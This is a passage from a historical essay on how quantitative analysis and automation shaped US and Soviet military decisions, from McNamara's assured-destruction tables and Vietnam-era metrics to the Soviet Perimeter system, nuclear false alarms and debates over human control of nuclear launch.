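The largest question was how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. McNamara wanted enough for *assured destruction*, a clear ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a Soviet surprise attack. To set a number, his analysts estimated how much damage different numbers of warheads would do, and he chose how much damage was enough.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book gives the first lines of their estimate. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. With 200 warheads, the figures would be 21 and 72 per cent. The second hundred would therefore add only 6 percentage points to the share of people killed and 13 to the share of industry destroyed. An earlier version of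 the calculation, which McNamara presented in 1964, starts with somewhat lower numbers and shows how the damage levels off as warheads are added. The last column here divides the extra deaths in each row by the extra warheads.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
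| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Each additional warhead does less damage because the first ones fall on the largest cities. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

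All of this is prediction and could be wrong. The table is based on the assumption that Soviet citizens had little protection from fallout. If the Soviet government built shelters across the country, the same 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million. The official figures also changed. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

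The table does not show how much destruction is enough. In a 1962 memorandum to Kennedy, McNamara admitted that nobody could answer that question precisely, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25 per cent of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry would be intolerable to any industrial nation. He later settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Enthoven and Smith call that threshold a judgement by the secretary of defense, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

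Interpolating between the rows of the 1964 table shows roughly how much the number of warheads depended on each assumption. A threshold of 25 per cent of the population requires about 330 delivered warheads, or about 560 if the Soviet Union builds shelters. If McNamara lowers the threshold to 20 per cent and there are no shelters, the number falls to about 220. American intelligence could look for shelters, but it could not find out whether 20 per cent was the right threshold, because that figure combined a guess about what would frighten Soviet leaders with a decision about how many people the United States was prepared to threaten to kill.

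A paper on deterrence published by Brookings (2012) makes the critics' case that the method let officials answer a very hard question with "apparent mathematical precision". Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists the different answers officials reached: Admiral Burke's 232 warheads, General Taylor's "few hundred" missiles and McNamara's own 400 megatons. These answers are closer together than the critics' complaint might suggest, and all are far below what the United States built. By 1967 it had more than 2,200 weapons on alert alone.

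Some of that excess was insurance against a surprise attack and Soviet missile defences, and some was politics. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser at the time, said that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a number that Congress would find acceptably large, when the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear policy, 2011). The calculation mainly gave McNamara a reason to refuse the larger requests.

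The calculations also gave McNamara a reason to refuse other proposals. Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, compared the whole range of programmes for limiting the damage a nuclear attack would do to the United States, which he described in *Thinking About America's Defense*. Enthoven's office found that very many people would die on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or 52 against missiles. McNamara told Johnson that trying to keep American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did would be very expensive and probably impossible.

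In the bridge example, civilian deaths counted against an attack, and RAND's air-base study left them out. In the assured-destruction table they count in favour, because the force has to be able to kill a fifth of the Soviet population. The calculation makes sense only as part of McNamara's effort to prevent the war in which those people would die, but nobody had to hate Russians to make it.

### Grading the hamlets

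The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against the Viet Cong, who were communist guerrillas, and the North Vietnamese army. According to *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990), the American effort centred on *pacification*, or bringing the countryside under the government's control, and *attrition*, or wearing the enemy down by killing his soldiers. Neither policy produced a front line that officials could follow on a map, so they built reporting systems to measure progress.

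The Hamlet Evaluation System, launched in 1967, measured pacification. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes it as a database of the population joined to a monthly survey. In its first version it worked like this:

1. An American adviser in each district answered eighteen questions about every hamlet there. Half concerned security, such as guerrilla activity nearby, and half concerned government and development, such as schools and clinics.
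2. The adviser graded each answer from A, the best, to E. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V.
3. A computer checked the returns and added them to a file that held each hamlet's location, population and past answers.
4. The computer turned the letters into numbers, from 5 for A to 1 for E, and averaged them. The average gave the hamlet its overall grade.
5. Officials added up the people living in A, B and C hamlets and reported them as relatively secure.

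The fourth step can obscure large differences between hamlets. A hamlet that scores 2 on all nine security questions and 4 on all nine development questions averages 3, which is a C, the same grade as a hamlet that scores 3 on everything. Guerrillas may enter the first hamlet every night, but because it has a clinic and a school, its people count toward the national total of the relatively secure. By weighting the questions equally, the designers decided that a clinic could make up for a guerrilla patrol, a judgment few villagers are likely to have shared.

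The first step had another weakness. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors" whose job was to turn village life into machine-readable data. But an adviser had to grade dozens of hamlets, spent little time in any of them and usually spoke Vietnamese poorly. He often relied on local officials, who had their own reasons to report success.

The Army's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968) examined the system, and the system's managers later revised the questions. The US National Archives (NARA, 2023) catalogues the surviving files in three versions, covering 1967–69, 1969–71 and 1971–74. The later versions used narrower factual questions and left the grading to the computer, so that an adviser could not easily tell how an answer would affect the score. Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online guide to the software, lists "Bayesian Score"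 among the programs that processed the advisers' answers.

*Bayesian* scoring starts with a probability for each possible grade and revises it after every answer. With only two grades, secure and contested, each might start at 50 per cent. The adviser then reports that guerrillas collected taxes in the hamlet this month. If that happens in 5 per cent of secure hamlets and 40 per cent of contested ones, the probability that this hamlet is secure falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 per cent. This improves on averaging because informative answers count for more than trivial ones, and a new clinic no longer cancels out guerrilla tax collection. But someone has to choose figures such as the 5 and 40 per cent, so the revision moved human judgement from the adviser in the district to the people who set them. It also made grades from before and after the change hard to compare.

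Feichtinger notes that the system was highly controversial even at the time. Hunt, in *New Directions*, writes that the Nixon White House considered its findings vague and ambiguous and knew that people were sceptical of claims based on the scores. Later scholars have viewed the data more favourably. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses them to study the killing of civilians and finds that it depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories predicted. This pattern would be surprising if the grades had been pure invention, though some of it could reflect how advisers habitually filled in the forms.

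These verdicts are compatible because they concern different uses. If every adviser rates hamlets half a grade too high, a comparison between two hamlets is still sound. In the northernmost military region, for instance, hamlets where a squad of US Marines lived alongside the local militia averaged 2.95 at one point, while all hamlets in the region averaged 1.60. That gap is worth looking into, even if the Marines had picked easier hamlets. But the same optimism would undermine a claim that two-thirds of the country is secure. A claim that security is improving is even less reliable if advisers are under growing pressure to report improvement.

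Advisers in Vietnam faced pressure to report progress. In "Lying in Politics" (The New York Review of Books, November 1971), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt repeats a story about an adviser who kept reporting that the Viet Cong still held hamlets in his area. His division commander told him, "you're writing our own report card in this country", and asked why he was failing them.

### The body count

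The criterion for attrition was the number of enemy dead. The strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the body count looked like a direct measure of American and South Vietnamese progress. Each commander also reported the count used to judge his own performance.

Two hypothetical battalions illustrate the problem with the body count. The first spends a month patrolling around ten villages, keeps the guerrillas out and kills three of them. The second sweeps through a valley with artillery support and reports sixty enemy dead, although twenty-five of them were farmers. By the body count, the second battalion has done twenty times as well. It raised its count by firing more freely and calling every corpse a guerrilla, and could have raised it further by making up another ten. RAND's economists had warned about criteria that were easy to measure but wrong.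 The wrong criterion in their bomber study produced a bad recommendation on paper, which the Air Force could reject, but the body count in Vietnam gave soldiers a reason to kill people they might otherwise have left alone.

More data could not correct the count. When errors are random, the average of a thousand reports is more accurate than any one of them. Here nearly all the errors were overstatements, so adding reports together only made the total overstatement larger.

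The military also had to compare the count with the size of the enemy's forces, which it called the order of battle. In 1967 American commanders and CIA analysts argued over whether the order of battle should include part-time village militia. The answer could determine whether the enemy appeared to be shrinking or growing. Suppose the enemy recruits 8,000 regular soldiers in a month and American units count 10,000 dead. If analysts leave out the militia and treat all the dead as regulars, the enemy appears to have shrunk by 2,000. But if 4,000 of the dead were militia, the regular army lost only 6,000 and grew by 2,000.

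### Igloo White and the trucks

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, within six months of the start of bombing in North Vietnam in 1965, McNamara was looking for an alternative. He took up an idea from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, for a barrier against infiltration. McNamara's plan, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called for fences, sensors and troops in the east and, mainly in Laos, a zone of mines and air strikes guided by sensors dropped from aircraft. He argued that the barrier, which would cost about $1 billion, would show that the United States only wanted to protect the South.

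The Laotian part became known as Igloo White. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some hung in the treetops and detected sound, and others stuck in the ground and detected vibration. They radioed their signals to an aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a centre in Thailand. There, IBM computers sorted the signals and analysts looked for convoys. If two sensors 600 metres apart responded ninety seconds apart, the trucks were moving at 24 kilometres an hour and would reach a point 4 kilometres up the road in ten minutes. The centre then sent aircraft to that point. People still approved the attacks, but crews often bombed at night, without seeing a truck, at a place and time that a computer had predicted.

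This was a real advance in finding traffic, but it was hard to measure what the bombs did. The Air Force reported tens of thousands of trucks "destroyed or damaged", and its claims for a single dry season exceeded some official American estimates of North Vietnam's whole stock of trucks. Intelligence analysts in Washington discounted the claims heavily. Reconnaissance aircraft the next morning found far fewer wrecks than the crews had reported. Sceptics joked that a monster in the Laotian jungle ate the trucks, while Air Force officers said the North Vietnamese dragged the wrecks away before dawn.

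The claims could have been true. Mechanics can repair a damaged truck, and a crew can hit it again, so one truck may appear in the count several times. The Soviet Union and China also kept sending new ones. But each explanation makes the count less useful, because the war in the South depended on how much cargo arrived. In the spring of 1972, after several years of this bombing, North Vietnam had enough supplies in place to invade with tanks and heavy artillery. *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's own history of the campaign, warns in its foreword that what "seems flawless in theory" or succeeds brilliantly in tests may fail in combat.

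Blackett had faced a similar problem with his depth charges, but the Royal Navy could check a change in tactics against submarines sunk and crews captured. In Laos nobody could inspect the roads. The system could detect trucks, but the campaign's managers had to rely on aircrews' estimates of how many were destroyed, which was the result that mattered.

### Arendt's charge and the analysts' reply

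Arendt wrote her essay about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that McNamara had commissioned. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the history, gave it to the press in 1971. Arendt was struck by memoranda that assigned percentages to the risks and returns of military action. To her, they sometimes read as if a machine, rather than a group of officials, had been "let loose in Southeast Asia". She charged that the officials she called the problem-solvers "did not judge, they calculated". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum soon drew a similar distinction in his criticism of computers themselves.

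Arendt argued that the facts were available. In 1964 the CIA told Johnson that the fall of Laos and South Vietnam would probably not bring down the rest of the region quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. She thought the agency's analysts could be accurate because nobody judged them on progress. In her account, the problem-solvers had these reports but lost sight of them by translating everything into quantities, from which they calculated results that did not come true.

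Arendt discusses a memorandum according to which a certain action would probably not lead to a general war. Even if the odds were eighty to twenty against war, she argues, it would not follow that a statesman could choose the action, because the danger is too enormous and cannot be calculated. A defender of expected value can agree that the odds alone don't justify the action. If a general war is a thousand times worse than the gain is good, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1,000, or about −199, so the action should be rejected. But no study of past events could provide the figure of a thousand. Arendt wanted people to use judgement to weigh such a danger, which the percentages in the memoranda could not replace.

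Enthoven and Smith published their defence in the same year. They argued that their office had no part in the decision to go to war and only a small one in how the generals fought it, and that Vietnam suffered from too little systematic analysis. When the analysts did study the fighting, they doubted the official numbers. They found that the enemy started most of the engagements and could therefore limit its losses by fighting less often. If so, attrition could not work however many troops the United States sent, and a high body count showed mainly that the enemy was willing to accept the losses.

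Arendt's own essay supports them on the main point. She notes that the bombing of North Vietnam went ahead against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts. Walt Rostow, an adviser to Johnson, had persuaded himself, on a hunch rather than from any model, that the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh would give in to save his new factories. Arendt traces the disaster to an anti-communist ideology that treated every local war as part of one conspiracy, and she says outright that the problem-solvers' methods were not its root.

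The analysts have a good answer to the accusation that models led officials to choose the war, but a weaker one to criticism of how officials ran it and described it to the public. The demand for monthly figures suited the Pentagon that McNamara had built, and officers who learned that he wanted numbers supplied them, even if an office within the same organisation distrusted the figures. Ctrl + All's *Glossary* (2024) even credits the hamlet system to the assistant secretary for program analysis and evaluation, the later title of Enthoven's post, though that may only reflect who ended up with the files.

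### Calm memoranda and the fear of humiliation

The Pentagon's calculations show little of the anger or vengefulness that worries advocates of the emotion argument. In 1965 McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, set out American aims as percentages: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to let its people have a better and freer way of life. Two years later McNamara wrote that the picture of a superpower "killing or seriously injuring a thousand non-combatants a week" was not a pretty one. Evidently a government can do harm on that scale without its leaders expressing anger in what they write.

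This is evidence that a calm procedure is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of anger. Angrier men in the Pentagon might well have bombed more heavily or used nuclear weapons, and nobody can rerun the war to find out. A calm memorandum is also poor proof that its author was calm. These men were also not machines, so a defender of the emotion argument can say that Vietnam never tested it.

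But McNaughton's list suggests that a machine might have changed little. Fear of humiliation is a feeling, and it entered American policy as the largest weight on the list, at 70 per cent. A computer given those weights would have felt no humiliation, but it would still have counted avoiding it as seven times as important as the lives that the South Vietnamese were able to lead. Replacing the officials who did the sums would have left the 70 per cent in place until somebody objected to it.

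## How close have states come to letting a machine decide on nuclear war?

RAND's 1954 air-base study proposed an automatic alarm that would send bombers into the air but leave the order to attack to people. Long-range missiles made it harder to be sure that order would come, because they could arrive within half an hour and kill the leaders who would have to give it. Planners on both sides looked for ways to guarantee retaliation even if those leaders were dead, and the simplest in theory was to let a machine order it.

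### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine controlled by a computer in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine extract from the book, describes a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and lie thousands of feet underground. A computer would receive signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device and kill everyone on Earth.

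Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, a doomsday machine looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, since any Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be ordering his own death. He then extended the idea to lesser offences. The United States could publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, supply the computer with world news, and announce that the machine would destroy the world if the Soviets violated the code. But the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a machine.

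Kahn wanted readers to reject the Doomsday Machine. The Hudson Institute, which he helped to found, lists the six qualities he looked for in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine does very well on the first four. It fails on control, because if deterrence broke down it would kill too many people and nobody could step in. Kahn also rejected a version without the computer, since he thought no government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

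Herman Kahn had worried that some colonel would read about the Doomsday Machine and formally request one, and was surprised that everyone he asked found it unacceptable. He was more troubled by a milder version he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which an attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other, because some people no longer found that bizarre. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague, recalls in an extract published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that Stanley Kubrick took the Doomsday Machine's name and concept from Kahn for the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

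### Why a threat is stronger if nobody can withdraw it

Suppose Soviet missiles have already destroyed America's cities. The president can kill fifty million Soviet citizens in return, but this will not bring back any of the dead Americans. Unless the strike destroys weapons that the enemy has yet to fire, a president who counts only future gains and losses has no reason to order it. An enemy who expects this reasoning may decide that attacking is safe. So before an attack, the president is better off being committed to retaliate, even though afterwards the president may have every reason to back out. A machine that nobody can switch off makes backing out impossible.

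Anger can also make the threat credible without a machine, if the enemy believes that the president would strike back in a rage even when it was pointless. Kahn's computer would follow a rule to do what a vengeful leader would do from feeling. The emotion argument assumes that an agent that doesn't want revenge won't take it. That is plainly false of this computer, which has no feelings but is designed to guarantee revenge because a calm person might hold back.

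Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack if the damage would be great enough. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if there is no retaliation, *D* the damage if there is, and *r* the probability of retaliation. Attacking has a positive expected value only when (1 − *r*) × *G* is greater than *r* × *D*, or when *r* is below *G* / (*G* + *D*). If the damage would be 99 times as great as the gain, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to remove the incentive. A machine adds little to deterring an attacker who reasons like this, because he can't be 99 per cent sure that a grieving president or a surviving submarine captain will do nothing. Automatic retaliation matters most against an attacker who thinks he can kill everyone able to give the order.

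But the machine could also go off by accident. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, it would be about 5 per cent over fifty years. To be worth having, the machine would have to reduce the chance of a deliberate attack over the same period by more than that, even if an accident were no worse than an attack, and an accident with Kahn's device would kill everybody.

### Perimeter

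The Soviet Union built the closest known thing to a machine that could decide on nuclear war. By the late 1970s its leaders feared *decapitation*, a strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the United States had encouraged this fear. President Carter signed a secret directive in 1980 that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials deliberately leaked that part. The Kremlin also feared that the Pershing II missiles due to be deployed in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

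The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Hoffman and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, both drew on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had helped to perfect it. Their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. Otherwise it lies dormant.
2. Sensors look for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
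3. If the sensors register explosions, the equipment checks the communication lines to the General Staff, the military high command. If a line is still working and no further sign of attack comes for a set time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shuts down.
4. If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground.
5. If the officers launch, command rockets take off and radio firing orders to whatever missiles have survived.

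On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart, but did not understand that it was watching a rehearsal. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the newspaper article that revealed the system, that the first was a command rocket. It relayed an order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. In a real war the signal would fire the missiles directly, without any action by their local crews.

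Witnesses who worked on the same forces disagree about whether the officers in the sphere were always necessary. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed General Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study. He said in December 1992 that the Dead Hand was in place and needed nobody to push a button, though it would be switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized".

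On balance, the evidence supports Surikov. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that another general, Danilevich, said the military had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several interviewees agreed with Korobushin. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws on documents as well as memories. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed switching on an automatic mode in a period of danger and warning the enemy that they had done so. The idea won too little support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

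The Soviet Union designed a machine that would have made the decision itself, but its high command rejected it. Perimeter, the system it kept, was still a drastic form of delegation, because it cut the number of people who had to pass on and obey a launch order from many to three or four. Podvig describes an incident in the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. People in the normal chain of command might stop a mistaken launch order in the same way, but they cannot do so when command rockets fire the missiles directly.

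Thompson asked Yarynich whether an officer alone in the bunker, with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed, wouldn't simply launch. Yarynich said he didn't know what he himself would do.

The United States had most of the parts, including command rockets and sensors, but never joined them into one system. For three decades it always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could order a launch if the ground command posts were destroyed. Thompson told KPBS (2009), a public radio station, that the effect was not very different from Perimeter's. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions, a policy Blair calls a doomsday machine with less gadgetry.

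### Did guaranteed revenge calm Soviet leaders?

A secret machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping the Dead Hand (Perimeter) secret was utter stupidity, as Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012). But Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, which it might have done even in secret. A leader facing an unclear radar signal could turn it on and wait, knowing that if the attack was real, "there still would be revenge", as Zheleznyakov put it.

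The threshold from RAND's bomber alarm, *c* / (*c* + *L*), makes their reasoning clearer. Here *c* is now the harm of launching by mistake, and *L* is the loss from waiting if the attack is real. Suppose a Soviet leader thinks that losing the chance to strike back would be half as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. He will launch once he is 67 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter cuts that loss to a twentieth of *c*, he will wait until he is 95 per cent sure, and by then explosions will probably have shown whether the attack is real.

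Once an attack is under way, though, much of *L* is the value that the leader places on revenge. Perimeter would have reassured a vengeful leader that retaliation would come, but made little difference to one who saw no point in retaliating. A machine can thus make a leader's anger less dangerous without removing it.

The claim comes from men who were defending their system decades later. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said instead that their purpose was to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. Surikov went further and said that informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, because they did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. Podvig, however, finds that official procedure relied on waiting for confirmed explosions. Perimeter fits Podvig's account best, but nobody has produced a case in which a leader held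 back because of the system.

### RAND's automated presidents

While Soviet engineers were finishing Perimeter, RAND was writing programs to play Soviet and American leaders, purely for study. At the Pentagon's prompting, it built what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a war game covering conventional and nuclear war worldwide. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a prototype in which programs could replace any or all of the players.

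The game used combat simulations, like RAND's earlier models, to calculate the results of battles. It used *expert systems*, a form of artificial intelligence in which programmers write a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, to make the leaders' choices. An invented rule for a Soviet leader might read: "If NATO has used nuclear weapons only on the battlefield, and the Soviet advance is still succeeding, continue without nuclear weapons." The program compared such rules with the state of the simulated war, issued orders, ran the combat models and then checked the rules again. RAND's analysts wrote more than one version of the Soviet leader, "Ivan", and the American leader, "Sam", with different temperaments and assumptions about the enemy.

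War games with human players take days of senior people's time, and no two are alike. If a game ends in nuclear war, nobody can tell whether the plan was bad or one player was reckless. With automated players, an analyst could run the same war again with a more cautious Ivan, or a week less warning, and see whether the plan still worked. A reader could also inspect and dispute the automated players' rules more easily than a human player's reasons.

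An automated Ivan could choose only among the responses its designers had thought of, and there was no nuclear war to check them against. If a hundred runs ended without escalation, that result would follow from the rules and would be poor evidence about the Kremlin. Human players could invent a move or notice that a rule had produced something absurd, but using them made the game unrepeatable again. Bennett and Davis reported that learning to use people and machines together effectively had proved very challenging. Researchers now use language models to play the leaders, and nobody can read a language model's rules as they could read Ivan's.

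### What doubt contributed to three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Damn Interesting's *The Apocalypses That Might Have Been* (2007) describes how missile crews beneath the Great Plains received an urgent alert that satellites had detected the launches. But the satellites had detected nothing, and the computers were showing data from a training exercise that had got into the live system. Officers found this out within minutes by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations.

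On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed Soviet missiles approaching, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The officers on duty did not believe the warning, because displays at different command posts showed different attacks and the sensors had detected none. After a second false alarm three days later, engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip.

In the best-known case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went automatically up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's picture did not show a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false.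 He later said that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that the system was new and known to make mistakes. An investigation reportedly found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult light.

Petrov's reasoning was sound as a judgment of probability. Suppose a new system gives a false alarm on one night in a hundred, and the chance of a surprise attack on any night is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, it is about ten thousand times as likely to be false as true. If international tension makes an attack a hundred times more likely, the alarm is still about a hundred times as likely to be false as true.

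A program could do that sum, and could also have compared the displays with the sensors in 1979 and 1980. But the officers could consider things that nobody had put into the warning system, such as what an attacker would be trying to achieve. Better software could take more of these considerations into account, but only those its designers foresaw. The officers also had a reason to look for a mistake, because they knew what might happen if they believed the alarm.

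Podvig thinks popular accounts, which often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerate the danger. Other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and Soviet leaders would probably have done no more than send a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible without giving one. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions. Accounts of the Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alarm in January 1995 should also be treated with caution. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase that day, but Podvig finds signs that officials only demonstrated it to him the day after.

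These episodes support the conclusion that a system that launched on the first computer warning would have had several chances to start a war by mistake. They don't prove that people are the safer part of the system, because people caused some of the alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar station, showing off his equipment to a senior party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. It displayed an attack from China, and headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The record also contains no real attack, so we can't tell from it how often the same scepticism would lead officers to dismiss a true warning.

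The time available to make a decision matters as much as the decision-maker's temperament, and that time depends on the weapons. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting each side's high-alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger, because Russia's missiles would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike as before.

### Would missile defence leave out the president?

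In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a missile shield, which critics called Star Wars. The best time to hit a missile is the few minutes when its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads. Hoffman found that Soviet planners considered loading 38 warheads instead of ten on each of their 308 largest missiles. That would have raised the total from about 3,000 warheads to almost 12,000, giving the defenders more reason to shoot before the warheads were released, when there would still be only 308 targets.

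A defence that had to fire within a minute or two of a launch could hardly wait for officers to find the president and brief him. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that he certainly hadn't told him.

Supporters of the shield could answer that shooting at a missile is very different from launching one. If the alarm is false, the country wastes some interceptors, while hesitating during a real attack might lead to the loss of a city. By this argument, the shield meets the same test as RAND's bomber alarm, since delay would be disastrous and a mistake would do little harm.

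The critics doubted that a mistake would be so harmless. Thompson reports that Soviet leaders saw the shield as a way to destroy the few missiles that survived an American first strike. During a crisis, they might have taken its sudden activation as the start of such a strike, particularly as some of the proposed weapons were themselves nuclear. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985 because he believed that nobody could trust software of that size which had never faced the conditions it was written for. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so the dispute ended without a test. The underlying disagreement was about whether defensive fire can be kept separate from the decision to go to war, which depends on what the enemy believes.

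### Pledges of human control

In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster weapons might leave the president too little time to respond. According to *The Pentagon's Next Project* in The Nation, they suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the nuclear forces. Yarynich described Perimeter as waiting for explosions and then handing the choice to an officer. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal goes further, because their system would make the decision itself in order to act faster than a person could.

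Some governments that possess nuclear weapons have publicly promised to leave the choice of using them to people. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the annual US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems that called for human control and oversight, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

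These statements rule out Kahn's computer and the automatic mode that the Soviet leadership refused. They probably don't rule out the Perimeter system that went on duty in 1985, because three or four officers in a bunker would have made the decision. They also set no standard for how good the information must be or how long the person must have to decide. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russia's nuclear doctrine has expressly allowed a launch on reliable data that missiles are on their way, before any has landed. A president who approved such a launch after a few minutes with a computer's assessment would still meet the pledges of human control, but would have less chance to doubt the machine than Petrov had.

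## Would a decision-maker without anger or the wish for revenge judge better?

Kahn's imaginary computer had no feelings, yet it would have retaliated for five explosions by killing everyone on Earth. People who make the emotion argument usually picture a more modest machine, either an armed robot on patrol or a program that chooses the weapon for a strike, and compare it with the tired, frightened or grieving people who do those jobs now. Army doctors and psychologists have studied whether such people judge badly and how much anger is to blame.

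### Arkin's six reasons

Ronald Arkin developed the argument at the Georgia Institute of Technology, partly with US Army money. He never claimed that robots would behave perfectly. He thought soldiers broke the laws of war often enough that a flawed robot could still do better. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in 2010, gave six reasons to expect this:

1. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target.
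2. It will eventually have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, including radar that can see through walls.
3. Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement, such as anger, frustration and fear.
4. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
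6. Working alongside soldiers, it can watch how everyone behaves and report abuses.

Most of these advantages do not depend on the absence of anger. A robot can risk waiting because losing it costs only money, but a drone pilot in Nevada can risk waiting too. Better sensors and faster processing would also help a human commander. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything on the list and still prefer a decision-support system with a person in charge.

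Arkin also designed the software. The robot's ordinary control program proposes an attack, and a separate component has to approve it before the weapon can fire. He called this component the *ethical governor*, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In outline, it works like this:

1. It looks for any rule that forbids the attack, such as a ban on firing at a hospital. One such rule is enough to stop it.
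2. It looks for an order that requires force against this kind of target. Without one, the robot may not fire, even if no rule forbids it.
3. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and discards any option whose harm is too great for the target's military value.
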